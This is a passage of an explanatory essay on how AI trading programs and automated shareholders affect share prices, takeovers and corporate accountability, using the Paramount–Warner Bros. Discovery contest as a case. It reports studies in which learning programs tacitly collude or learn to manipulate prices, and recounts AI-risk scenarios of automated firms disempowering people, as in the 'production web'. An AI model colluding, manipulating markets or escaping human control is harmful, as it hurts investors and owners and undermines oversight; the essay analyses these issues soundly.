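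The effect of good luck is temporary, because a program that overestimates a bold order keeps placing it until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Noise affects bold orders most, so the programs wrongly discard bold orders more often than cautious ones. They all profit from this mistake because they all make it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

In the noisy market, a program that the researchers forced to trade heavily again profited at the other program's expense, but the other program did not respond. Changing r, which sets how much weight the programs give to the future, also made little difference in this market. In the quiet market, programs that gave more weight to the future held back more. In both markets, the programs' advantage shrank as the number of competitors rose towards nine.

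### What this does to prices and to exit

The more the programs profited from holding back, the less informative prices became. Liquidity also fell, meaning the market maker had to absorb more of each random order itself. The study measures informativeness by how much informed traders' orders vary compared with noise traders' orders. If the two funds in the example captured three-quarters of a cartel's extra profit, they would sell about 583,000 shares in total instead of 667,000. The price would fall by $5.83 instead of $6.67, leaving out an eighth of the bad news it would have reflected if the funds had competed. On the study's measure, the price would be 23% less informative.

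An informed owner's sale that used to lower a company's share price by $6 would then lower it by only $5.25. A manager who owns a million shares and could gain $4 million from misbehaving would still be deterred if owners were certain to notice. But if owners might not notice, deterring the manager would require a 76% chance of being caught, up from 67%.

The model gives traders their information free, whereas real funds pay for research, so it leaves out an effect in the other direction. If holding back makes trading on bad news about 10% more profitable, funds have more reason to look for it and may catch more managers. Fast algorithms seemed to make research less rewarding in the pilot, whereas the programs here make it more rewarding but let less of what it finds reach the price. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

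Other informed sellers would also limit the damage. If the two funds hold back and sell 500,000 shares, a third fund with the same news does best by selling another 250,000. The price then falls to $42.50, lower than if only the first two had competed, so the problem should be worst in companies that very few investors study. The punishment strategy is also limited because it depends on informative prices but makes them less informative, as an earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues points out.

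The researchers have in mind a fund where one team finds the information and another uses the program to place the orders. The fund leaves only the trading to the program, but the program still influences how much the share price reflects a person's judgment.

### Whether this is collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement, communication or intent in their paper's summary. They define collusion by behaviour instead. On their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing, even though each could gain in the short run by trading more heavily at the others' expense.

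Some holding back is normal. Even a single informed fund in the example would sell only 500,000 shares, because selling more would worsen its price. But the programs held back more than competitors would, and in the quiet market they did so because of punishment. Brown's objection is stronger for the noisy market, where the programs were wrong about which orders were most profitable. Dou and colleagues accept that earlier researchers might not have called this collusion. Whether it counts as collusion matters to a court, but the bad news is missing from the price either way.

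Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, designed a test of whether traders hold back because rivals would punish heavier trading or because they have learned to do so in error. They copy a running market, force one trader to trade more heavily in the copy, and check whether its rival responds. Their Q-learning programs' trading was 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, but the rival never responded, and heavier trading was profitable. Programs that counted only the current round's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less. With very little noise the rival did respond, but too weakly to make heavier trading unprofitable.

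These results support the bad-luck explanation. They are weaker evidence against the punishment explanation, because Dou and colleagues found that punishment requires a large group of investors, and Tran and Yu's market, which was close to Kyle's original, did not include one.

### Whether real funds' programs would learn this

The simulated programs in the paper by Dou and colleagues took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round for every second that the US market is open, that would take from more than three years to almost 8,500. Hao Yang, an economist who discussed the paper at a 2025 workshop, doubted that real trading programs train for so long or have enough data, since market conditions keep changing.

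Dou and colleagues reply that funds often train programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. That answers the objection about time, but the programs in the study learned alongside each other, whereas a fund's simulated market contains only the fund's guess at what its rivals do. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, a 2026 paper about programs that set prices for goods, found that newer learning methods reached collusion faster than Q-learning in some runs, which weakens the objection about time a little further.

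The programs in the main experiments were also identical. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that identical programs help collusion but aren't essential to it, and that no fund would want a better program because its rivals would copy it and everyone's profits would vanish. The second claim is hard to believe, because hedge funds compete by trying to trade better than each other. In Tran and Yu's market, a program that traded more heavily for one round gained 23% of a round's competitive profit, and no other program punished it. Tran and Yu also removed the bias by having the programs calculate what the orders they didn't place would have earned. A fund with good engineers could make the same correction.

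Programs of different types may also fail to cooperate. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a language model with a Q-learning program in a pricing game, and the two did not reach lasting collusion in any run.

Goldstein (2026), who co-wrote the study, defended simulations at a European Central Bank forum. Data on real AI traders are scarce, and he argued that experiments on algorithms carry over to the real world more easily than experiments on people. This is true if funds use similar algorithms, but outsiders rarely know which ones they use. For now, the study shows that this kind of restraint can arise but gives little evidence of how common it is.

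### Experiments with language models

A language model starts with broad general knowledge instead of an empty table, so it may trade differently. Tran and Yu gave several models a plain description of the market and told them to maximise profit. None punished a rival unless instructed to, and their profits were at or below the competitive level. When allowed to send messages, one small model proposed acting together in about 80% of them, but it never threatened its rival or responded when the rival traded more heavily.

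Some of these models still appeared to collude. The weaker ones placed similar orders whether the market was thin or deep (able to absorb large orders without much change in price), so they traded as little as a cartel would in a deep market and far too much in a thin one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which reasoned before each order, stayed close to the competitive level in both. A better model's trades may therefore make the price reflect more of its information, though Tran and Yu didn't test other companies' leading models or agents with access to tools.

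Herding can also keep information from reaching the market. Hansen (2025) defines it as disregarding private information to follow market trends. Suppose two funds have sold a retailer's shares, and a third fund's research finds that the company is well run. If the third fund sells anyway, the price falls further instead of reflecting that research.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models take part in classic experiments on herding. The main experiment had originally tested finance professionals, according to slides by Lee (2026). The models relied mostly on their private information and herded less than the people had. But they followed others when the researchers explicitly guided them to maximise profit and following was the rational choice.

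Less herding would make exit work better, because each sale would be more likely to reflect the seller's own view of the company. But the experiment depends on traders having information of their own, which investors who use the same chatbot may lack.

Studies of whole markets differ on how sensibly language models trade. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes one experiment in which language models kept prices close to the asset's true value, with smaller bubbles than human traders produce, and another in which they were about as imperfectly rational as people. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), prices rose above the true value early in a 20-round market and then fell back, much as they do in experiments with people. This happened whether the traders all used the same model or a mix of models.

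In experiments on when investors pull their money out, language models made decisions closer to economic theory than Q-learning programs did, according to an interview published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025). The Q-learning programs tended to move together and often all withdrew too early.

Programs that can plan several steps ahead may cause a different problem. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulated traders that learned to work together to push a price above or below its true value, draw in investors who follow trends, and then reverse their trades at a profit. If real programs learned to do the same, they could drive down a well-run company's share price for a while.

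## A contested takeover and who decides to sell

A share price that trading programs have pushed too low does more damage if somebody takes advantage of it to buy the whole company. Most of the people who decide on a takeover are easy to identify, unlike most sellers of shares. In October 2026 Paramount, the film and television company that owns CBS, bought Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO and CNN, after a contest that lasted about a year.

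### How Paramount bought Warner

The *Proxy Statement* (2026), in which Paramount asked Warner's shareholders for their votes, gives an almost day-by-day account, but only from Paramount's side. Warner's shares closed at $12.54 on 10 September 2025. The next day news outlets reported that Paramount was preparing an offer, and the shares rose nearly 30%, to about $16. On 14 September David Ellison, Paramount's chief executive, visited his counterpart at Warner, David Zaslav, at home and offered $19 a share.

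| Date | Paramount's offer per share | Response from Warner |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2025 | $19.00, 60% in cash and the rest in Paramount shares | The board rejected it |
| 30 September | $22.00, 67% in cash | The board rejected it |
| 13 October | $23.50, 80% in cash | The board rejected it and invited other bids |
| 20 November | $25.50, 85% in cash | Warner's bankers called it "not compelling" |
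| 1 December | $26.50, all in cash | The board wanted firmer financing |
| 4 December | $30.00, all in cash | Warner signed a deal with Netflix instead |
| February 2026 | $31.00, all in cash | The board accepted |

Netflix wanted only Warner's film studio and streaming business. Shareholders would have received up to $27.75 a share from Netflix, plus shares in a new company that would own CNN and the other television networks. On 8 December Paramount took its offer of $30 a share directly to the shareholders.

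In February Netflix gave Warner seven days to negotiate with Paramount, according to the encyclopedia article *Proposed acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery by Paramount Skydance*. Paramount raised its offer to $31, and Netflix withdrew on 26 February. The US Justice Department approved the merger in June, according to TMZ's *U.S. Justice Department Approves Paramount & Warner Bros. Discovery Merger* (2026). The companies closed the deal on 6 October after a legal fight with 12 state attorneys general (Manfredi, *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*, 2026). Shareholders received about $31.02 a share, according to Daily Voice's *Paramount Completes $111B Warner Bros. Megamerger* (2026). That was 147% more than the price before the first reports.

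Paramount and Warner had discussed a merger on and off since 2023. In the summer of 2025 Paramount's leaders concluded that the businesses would fit together well and that they had to hurry because Warner planned to split in two. Manne had in mind takeovers in which a bidder replaces bad managers. Paramount instead offered to make Zaslav co-chief executive of the combined company, although the job eventually went to Ynon Kreiz, according to ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026). The low share price may still have helped make Warner a target. The shares had languished under Zaslav until Paramount showed interest, according to Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026).

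Paramount also had to persuade people to finance its $30 offer, which needed $40.7 billion from investors and up to $54 billion from Bank of America, Citigroup and the investment firm Apollo. When Warner's board worried that some investors might back out, the Ellison family and the investment firm RedBird guaranteed the whole $40.7 billion.

### How a tender offer works

In a tender offer, the bidder announces a price, a deadline and conditions. Shareholders who want to accept hand their shares to an agent, who counts them. They can normally take the shares back until the deadline. If the bidder gets enough shares and the other conditions are met, it buys them. Otherwise, it returns them or extends the deadline. Paramount needed more than half of Warner's 2.48 billion shares to take control.

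| Date | Warner shares tendered to Paramount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | 397,252 | 0.02% |
| 21 January 2026 | 168.5 million | 6.8% |
| 9 February 2026 | 42.3 million | 1.7% |

The December count comes from Paramount (2025), the January count from Paramount (2026), and the February count from *Paramount raises offer for Warner as it seeks to fight off Netflix* (Grantham-Philips, 2026).

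The small number of shares tendered is a poor guide to what shareholders wanted. While the board stood by Netflix and regulators were still reviewing the bid, Paramount could not complete its purchase, so shareholders gained nothing by tendering early. Tendered shares are also harder to sell on the market, because the owner has to withdraw them first. These drawbacks may partly explain why the number fell after the 21 January deadline, which Paramount extended. Netflix had also just improved its offer by making it all cash.

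Some shareholders tendered their shares to encourage higher bids. Mario Gabelli, a fund manager whose firm and funds held almost 5.7 million shares, told Fortune (2025) that he supported Paramount's offer because he wanted the two companies to keep bidding against each other. He expected Paramount to end up paying more than $30, and it did. An automated rule that accepted the highest available offer would also have tendered, but not as a way to raise the price.

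Paramount finally bought Warner through a merger, which shareholders approve by voting. This avoids the free-rider problem, because a merger that wins the vote converts everyone's shares into cash, including those of owners who voted against it. On 23 April owners cast more than 1.7 billion votes in favour and about 16.3 million against, Axios reports. The votes in favour made up 99% of the votes for or against, and represented about 68% of all Warner's shares.

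A shareholder who ignored the tender offer kept the shares, but one who ignored the earlier vote on the Netflix deal would in effect have voted against it, because the deal needed a majority of all outstanding shares. Brokers weren't allowed to vote customers' shares without instructions. If many private investors leave their accounts to trading agents that can't vote, mergers could become harder to approve even when nobody objects to them.

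### Who owned Warner's shares

Boardroom Alpha, a data service, listed the largest holders before a shareholder meeting planned for March 2026. Most were companies best known for index funds.

| Holder | Share of Warner |
|---|---|
| Vanguard Capital Management | 6.26% |
| State Street | 5.08% |
| Vanguard Portfolio Management | 4.12% |
| BlackRock | 2.99% |
| Geode | 2.47% |
| Pentwater, a hedge fund firm | 2.00% |

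The first five together held about 21%, although some of those shares may have been in actively managed funds. Index funds can't sell a company's shares just because the price looks good, but their staff can vote on a merger. A takeover therefore lets these owners choose whether to sell, which they can't do on an ordinary day.

Together, 1,291 institutions reported holding 70% of Warner's shares at the end of March, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Security Snapshot*. The remaining 30% belonged to private investors, company insiders and institutions that did not have to report, but the filings don't show how much each group held.

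Active investors disagreed about the offers. Pentwater told the board that it had breached its duty to shareholders by turning Paramount down, whereas the fund manager Harris Oakmark agreed with the board, according to Stocktwits' *Paramount Offer Causes Division Among Warner Bros’ Biggest Backers*. The choice was hard because nobody knew what the shares in the new television company would be worth. Warner's own bankers put them at $0.72 to $1.65 based on estimates of the company's future cash flows, but higher using other methods. The cash from Netflix could also have fallen to $21.23 if Warner could not put enough debt onto the television company. A model could have calculated these values in seconds, but somebody still had to decide which method to believe.

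### What merger arbitrage funds do

After a bid, many long-term owners sell on the market instead of waiting to see if the deal closes. The buyers are often merger arbitrage funds, which hope to collect the difference between the market price and the offer. If P is the market price, O the offer, D the price the shares would fall back to if the deal failed, and p the chance of success, the shares are worth

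P = p × O + (1 − p) × D

which gives

p = (P − D) ÷ (O − D)

Suppose a bidder offers $30 for shares that would otherwise be worth $20, and the shares now trade at $28.50. The implied chance of success is 8.5 ÷ 10, or 85%. A fund that buys at $28.50 gains $1.50 if the deal closes and loses $8.50 if it fails, so it breaks even on average if the deal has an 85% chance of closing. A fund that thinks the chance is 95% has reason to buy.

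Warner's shares traded at $28.17 on 2 March, just after the two companies agreed to merge (InsideArbitrage, *An Offer Warner Bros. Could Not Refuse*, 2026), and at $28.77 on 31 August (InsideArbitrage, *Paramount’s Warner Bros. Deal Has Everything But a Closing*, 2026). The hardest part is choosing D. An obvious choice is $12.54, the price before the bid. But Netflix had shown that another buyer would pay much more for most of the company, so a fund might have expected the shares to fall only to $20.

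| Implied chance that the $31 deal would close | If D is $12.54 | If D is $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March 2026 | 85% | 74% |
| 31 August 2026 | 88% | 80% |

The formula also leaves out the time until the deal closes. A fund that wants to earn 5% a year and expects to wait six months would value the $31 at about $30.25 today, which raises the first figure from 85% to 88%. A fund that bought on 31 August made about 8% in five weeks.

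A program can do this arithmetic for every announced deal and place the orders. Estimating the chance that a deal will succeed is harder to automate, because it depends on judges, officials and rival bidders, and each large deal has its own legal problems. According to Semafor, most of the Warner investors Ellison met in December were from merger arbitrage funds, and they wanted to know whether regulators in the United States and Europe would approve the bid. Hedgeweek reported that such funds were buying because they expected at least one bidder to raise its offer. People were therefore making at least some of the judgments in this case, but filings list only what the funds own, so they don't show how much of the trade is automated.

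Merger arbitrage also changes who decides the outcome. When a saver sells at $28, the fund that buys the shares may then vote on the merger. The fund doesn't care whether Warner makes good films or has honest managers, except where this affects the deal. Activist investors may buy in for similar reasons. Herbst-Bayliss reported for Reuters that Sachem Head, an activist hedge fund, more than doubled its stake to nearly 8 million shares in the quarter when Warner agreed to the Netflix deal.

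### How a board can resist the market

Under American law, a merger needs the board's agreement before shareholders can vote on it. Warner's board used this power to hold out while its shareholders could see an offer far above the old price. Holding out early in the contest worked well for shareholders. A trading agent told to sell any share that rose by 25% would have sold Warner shares in September for about $16, roughly half of what owners who held on received a year later.

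A board can also make bidders promise not to bypass it. Paramount had to sign an 18-month standstill before Warner would show it confidential accounts. Under this agreement, Paramount could not make a tender offer or otherwise try to buy the company without the board's consent. The standstill would end early if Warner agreed to merge with another company. The Netflix deal therefore released Paramount from it on 5 December, and Paramount launched its tender offer three days later.

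The strongest defence is the poison pill, which makes buying a large stake without the board's approval very expensive. Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $50 each, and its pill takes effect when anyone buys 15%. A bidder buys 15 million shares for $750 million. Every other shareholder can now buy one new share at half price for each share they own. If they all do, they pay $2.1 billion for 85 million new shares. The company is then worth about $7.1 billion, or $38.50 a share. The bidder's stake has shrunk from 15% to 8% and lost more than $170 million in value.

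Bidders almost never trigger the pill. They stop below the limit and negotiate, because the board can cancel the pill if it likes the offer. They can also ask shareholders to replace the directors with people who will cancel it. The pill applies equally to a human bidder and to an AI system buying shares on its own. It can't prevent thousands of independent programs from selling, but it can stop anyone from using the resulting low price to take control quickly.

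Boards may also use these powers to protect themselves. A chief executive who would lose a well-paid job in a takeover has a reason to find the offer inadequate. Paramount accused Warner's board of favouring Netflix, and Pentwater accused it of not engaging fully with Paramount, according to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Discovery Shareholder Pentwater Capital Management Says Paramount’s Revised Bid*. The board replied that Paramount's offer was too low and more likely to fall through (Warner Bros. Discovery, 2026). Paramount later paid more, so the board was at least right that it could get a better price.

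### Whether a low share price attracts a bid

Manne's theory requires bidders to notice when a company's shares are cheap. Early studies found little sign of this, perhaps because investors who expect a bid push the price up. A low price may attract a bidder, but the shares no longer look cheap just before the bid.

In *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (2012), Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang tried to separate the two effects. They first estimated what each company could be worth, based on the values of successful companies with similar characteristics. The discount is the gap between this estimate and the company's market value. If a company could be worth $100 million but its market value is $70 million, its discount is 30%.

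The researchers then looked for falls in price that had nothing to do with the company. One cause is savers withdrawing money from mutual funds, which forces the funds to sell shares even in companies their managers like. They calculated how much each fund would have sold if it had cut all its holdings by the same percentage, and used this to predict the price falls.

A company at the 75th percentile of discount was only one percentage point more likely to receive a bid the following year than one at the 25th percentile. When the researchers used only the price changes linked to withdrawals, the difference was seven points, which would roughly double the average company's 6.2% chance.

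The expectation of a bid also made the discount look smaller. In an earlier version of the paper, Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang (2011) estimated that a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a takeover was associated with a discount 1.2 percentage points smaller. About a third of this comes from the premium bidders pay. If the premium is 40%, a 1% chance of receiving it is worth 0.4% of the share price. The rest may come from takeovers expected in later years, or from new technology that makes a company both more valuable and more attractive to buyers.

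This can stop a useful takeover. Suppose a badly run company's shares trade at $70 and would be worth $100 under a bidder's control, and the bidder would normally pay a 40% premium, or $98. If investors think there is an even chance of such a bid, the price rises to $84. A 40% premium would now bring the bid to almost $118, more than the shares would be worth to the bidder, so it gives up. The expectation of a takeover has protected the managers from one. Edmans and colleagues suggest that this may be why some chief executives openly worry about being taken over.

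Similarly, Paramount's first offer for Warner was 52% above the share price before the news reports, but only about 17% above the price after them. Paramount measured all its premiums from the earlier price, which it called "unaffected".

Later research casts serious doubt on the seven points. The standard measure of forced selling divides the value of the funds' sales, at the old price, by the value of all trading in the shares, at current prices. If funds have to sell 1 million of the 10 million shares traded and the price stays at $50, the measure is 10%. If bad news about the company halves the price, the measure rises to 20%, although the funds have sold no more shares. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that once this error is removed, withdrawals barely lower prices and many published results based on the measure disappear. Berger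 (2019) found that selection bias explained similar results about companies' financial decisions. The one-point link doesn't depend on the measure, but it is small and doesn't show that the low price caused the bid.

The dispute matters for automated trading because the funds in the study sold by rule, without judging the company. If the original result is right, index funds meeting withdrawals or a program selling across the whole market could make a well-run company a takeover target. Ordinary withdrawals move prices too little to do this if Wardlaw is right, although a larger shock, such as the trucking sell-off, still might.

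Exit has a further problem, which Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang model in *Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage*. Companies can respond to their own share prices. If an investor sells short because a company is about to make a bad acquisition, the managers may see the price fall and drop the deal. The company is then worth more, and the investor loses money. Investors may therefore hold back from selling on bad news, so it reaches the price more slowly than good news.

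### How software could choose targets

Bidders can already find targets with the discount that Edmans and colleagues calculated, which requires only a formula and company accounts. An AI system could update it every night for thousands of companies. The system could also read filings and local news for signs that an owner might sell, such as a founder close to retirement or a dispute between directors. A bidder's staff would then choose only among the companies the system had listed, as staff do at Norway's fund.

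Paramount's account of how it chose Warner describes discussions among its leaders and doesn't mention such a list. It had little need for one, since there are few large Hollywood studios and Ellison's company had just bought another. Software would be more useful to a private equity firm looking for one neglected manufacturer among thousands, or to an activist fund that wants to buy 5% of a badly run company before anyone else notices it. It is hard to establish how many of these firms and funds rely on AI, because buyers have little reason to reveal how they found a target.

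### How much of the decision was human

| Step | Who decided in Warner's case | What a machine could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Ellison and Paramount's directors | Rank companies by price and fit |
| Financing | The Ellison family, RedBird, other investors and banks | Estimate the risk of lending |
| The board's response | Warner's directors, with bankers and lawyers | Value the offers, although Delaware law requires directors to be people |
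| Selling on the market | Mostly unknown | Decide and place the orders |
| The shareholder vote | Fund staff and individual owners | Recommend a vote, or cast it under standing instructions |
| Regulation | Officials, state attorneys general and courts | Analyse the effect on competition |

This contest mostly supports the view that takeovers remain a human decision. Ellison could have stopped at any of his first six offers, and Netflix chose not to beat the seventh. Machines may have made many of the decisions at only one step, selling shares on the market, and those sales changed who would vote more than what Paramount paid.

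But people also relied on prices they hadn't set. Paramount's first offer was a premium over $12.54, a price set in a market where programs place most of the orders. If the shares had been trading at $10, the same 52% premium would have given $15.20 instead of $19. Rival bidding later made this starting point much less important, because Paramount and Netflix had to think about what Warner was worth to them.

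Most targets don't have two large companies bidding against each other. If a single bidder offers a 40% premium, every dollar that automated selling takes off the share price before the bid costs the owners $1.40 a share, unless the board realises the price is too low and holds out for more.

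## The scenario of an AI-run company with automated shareholders

People managed both Paramount and Warner, but two well-known texts on the risks of AI describe hypothetical companies in which software does the managers' work. Neither text is mainly about shareholders, but software could also buy, hold and sell these companies' shares on people's behalf. The theory of exit helps show how much those people could still restrain such a company.

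### Two accounts of companies that stop needing people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes a "production web" of automated companies. In the first version, technology firms sell software that recommends business decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Within a few years, software and robots replace the workers at most of these companies, which trade largely with each other. Their goods are cheap and plentiful, so nobody can easily prove in court that the companies do harm. The companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people can no longer survive.

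The owners hardly appear in the scenario. The "concerned and overwhelmed Board members" who represent them can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". In a faster version, an automated organisation that has done well in the stock market buys controlling shares in many large property companies, so software becomes the owner too. Critch tells four versions, changing which jobs software takes over and in what order, to argue that competition leads to the same result each time.

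Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more general argument about economies, governments and cultures. They think these systems serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems need human labour and thought to work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages and therefore much of their influence as customers.

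Kulveit and colleagues describe "powerful incentives for investors to allocate capital toward AI-driven enterprises", which can grow more cheaply than companies that depend on people. They accept that people might still share in the growth by owning capital, but with less and less say in economic decisions. In their most extreme scenario, financial markets "might move too quickly for human participants to engage with them". In discussing the economy, they don't work out how automated shareholders would trade or vote.

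Both texts are scenarios, not forecasts with evidence for each step. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

### What a mandate to earn returns leaves out

A problem with automated shareholders can arise without anything as dramatic as a production web:

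1. Owners give a program a mandate to earn the highest return it can at an acceptable risk.
2. The program sells a company's shares only when it expects them to earn too little.
3. A company can harm its owners in ways that don't reduce its profits.
4. The program doesn't sell because of this harm, so the share price doesn't fall and the managers lose nothing.

Suppose a chemical company saves money by dumping waste in a river, which adds $1 to the value of each share. The owners live downstream, and the damage to their water costs them $5 for each share they hold, so they would be $4 a share better off if the company stopped. But a program that counts only returns buys the shares because of the extra $1. The share price correctly reflects the company's profits, and the price fall dP in the formula for the threat of exit is now minus $1. A chief executive with a million shares therefore gains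 $1 million by dumping the waste, even though it harms the owners.

A human fund manager with the same mandate would also buy, so this flaw is much older than AI. Norway's fund had a separate procedure for ethical exclusions because its ordinary divestments are meant only to make money.

American company law has the same narrow focus. In an opinion published by Delaware Courts, a shareholder with investments in many companies argued that directors can raise their own company's value while harming the wider economy. The judge kept the traditional rule that directors' duties concern their own company, and remarked that the shareholder had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", meaning costs that fall on others.

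### Why selling on moral grounds does so little

An owner who objects to the dumping can sell even though the shares are profitable. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) calculates how much such selling changes a company's cost of capital, the return it has to offer investors. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of US stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. On these figures, their selling changes the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 percentage points). A company that raised $100 million for a factory would have to earn about $4,400 more a year on it.

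The effect is small because the shares these investors avoid and the shares they keep tend to rise and fall together, so other investors will swap one for the other at almost the same price. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices changed little when companies joined or left the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund.

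The theory of exit would predict this result. Other traders learn nothing about profits from a sale on moral grounds, so they treat it much like the pension fund's sale every January. The result may be too pessimistic for companies whose chief executive's wealth depends heavily on performance, where Saint-Jean found that exit did work. A sale can also draw attention to something that will cost the company money, such as a likely lawsuit.

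### Why voting can do more

In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared selling shares with voting in a model where a company can pay a cost d to avoid doing harm h. Each investor gives some weight λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, to other people's welfare. An investor with λ = 0.1 would give up $1 to bring others more than $10.

The researchers illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic substance into the Ohio River instead of burning it safely. The incinerator would have cost $19 million, and the pollution did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, though the researchers have no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

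| Owner | Own loss if DuPont pays for the incinerator | Net gain to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A family with 20% of DuPont | $3.8 million | $335 million |
| An investor with $500,000 spread across the whole market | $0.19 | $331 million |

The family would choose the incinerator only if it valued a dollar to other people at more than about one cent of its own money. The small investor would vote for it even if she cared almost nothing about others. If most shareholders are like her, the incinerator rightly wins the vote, and all shareholders share the cost, including those who voted against it.

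A shareholder has to care much more about others to sell her shares than to vote for a cleanup. If some investors refuse to own polluters, the shares become slightly cheaper and less scrupulous investors buy them. In the model, the proportion of companies that clean up is therefore smaller than the proportion of investors who divest, unless everyone does. Each person who divests also gives up profit for a small effect. With DuPont's figures, nobody divests unless some investors would give up 19 cents to bring others about $4.70. In a vote, giving up the same 19 cents brings a gain of $331 million.

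The result depends on most shareholders caring at least slightly about others. If most care only about money, voting achieves nothing and selling works better, although selling still doesn't clean up every company. A market full of return-seeking programs behaves like a market of selfish investors, because the programs would vote against the incinerator even if every saver behind them would gladly give up the 19 cents. Voting can also go too far, because shareholders who consider the pollution but not the cost would support clean-ups that cost more than they are worth.

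Funds can pass on savers' wishes by asking them before a vote, letting them cast the votes themselves, or publishing a voting policy that savers can choose. Broccardo and colleagues also describe a green fund that charges its investors for putting proposals to other shareholders. If a proposal at DuPont cost $1 million, an investor willing to pay $1 to bring others $331 would join the fund. Robinhood's AI agent cannot vote, but one that could might make it easier to pass on savers' wishes by applying one statement of a saver's views to thousands of votes.

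Automation could make promises to divest more believable. Investors who promise not to hold polluters' shares have a reason to buy them back once enough companies have cleaned up, and nobody can easily check whether they have. An automated shareholder could follow a public mandate that its owner couldn't change for several years. However, Broccardo and colleagues also think that divestment campaigns work partly through publicity, because each famous institution that joins makes the news. Thousands of agents selling a few shares each would attract little of that attention.

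### How a takeover can undo a vote

A bidder can reverse a shareholder vote for a cleaner company. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 if it polluted, but trade at $90 because shareholders have voted to stop the pollution. A bidder that cares only about money offers $95 for any shares it can get. It also announces that, if it wins a majority, it will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $92.

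| | The bid succeeds | The bid fails |
|---|---|---|
| She accepts the offer | $95 | $95 |
| She refuses the offer | $92 | $90 |

A small shareholder does better to accept the bid whether or not it succeeds, even if she voted for the clean-up, because her few shares won't decide the outcome. The bidder wins, starts polluting again and gains $5 a share. This reverses Grossman and Hart's problem, in which shareholders block a useful bid, because here the threat of a lower price makes them accept a harmful one.

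A well-meaning bidder can't easily do the opposite, because it would have to pay $100 for shares that its policy would reduce to $90. Broccardo and colleagues call the overall tendency "amoral drift". In the United States, poison pills and recent court decisions limit this drift by making it hard to buy a company when most of its shareholders object. Without those barriers, software that ranks companies by the gap between their price and their potential value would tend to pick out companies that had given up profit on principle.

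### Companies that write for machines

A return-seeking program also has to estimate returns, and a company that knows how the program does this can try to influence the estimate. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied whether companies write differently when they expect software to read their reports. They collected 438,752 annual and quarterly reports that companies filed with the SEC between 2003 and 2016, along with the SEC's records of downloads. They counted a download as a machine's if it came from a known web crawler, or from an internet address that downloaded more than 50 companies' reports that day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to a summary of the paper's 2023 version.

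Cao and colleagues scored how easily a program could process each report, for example by separating tables from text and extracting the numbers. In their summary, a one-standard-deviation rise in expected machine downloads was associated with a rise of 0.24 standard deviations in this score. Other downloads had no meaningful link with the score. Clearer formatting helps investors, and trading started sooner after companies with many machine readers filed their reports.

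The choice of words is more worrying. Like the news-reading programs of 2013, many programs that read company reports score them by their words. They measure the proportion that are negative. A company that replaces 50 of the 200 negative words in a 10,000-word report with neutral ones lowers its score from 2% to 1.5% without changing any facts.

Researchers and investors had long used a general list of negative words from Harvard. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list designed for finance, which became a leading source for trading programs. Companies that expected many machine readers then began to avoid words on the new list but not the old one. Cao and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and found that the link between machine downloads and fewer negative words became more than three times as strong after 2011. Better business results can't easily explain this,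 because they should have reduced the negative words on both lists. The companies also used fewer words that suggest lawsuits or uncertainty, such as "claimant" and "contingency".

Managers seem to adapt their voices too. In recordings of 43,462 conference calls between 2010 and 2016, voice-analysis software rated managers as more positive, and slightly more excited, at companies with more machine readers. The published version of the study adds a second test based on BERT, a language model available since 2018. According to the abstract on researcher Cao's university page, the adaptation is stronger among companies that need outside funding or face a lower risk of lawsuits.

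This doesn't prove that the companies fooled anyone, since investors can adjust for a change in tone. But a program trained on old reports reflects only how companies wrote before they knew about the program. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people act on it.

Companies are also adapting to modern language models, which process much more than lists of words. *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (2026), from DFIN, a firm that helps companies prepare their filings, offers advice on how to do this. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) tested whether a company could use one language model to improve its statements about climate targets before another model scored them. When the researchers required accuracy, the first model made the writing clearer, described the company's plans at greater length, or added aspirations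 that nobody could verify, all of which a company could do without cutting its emissions.

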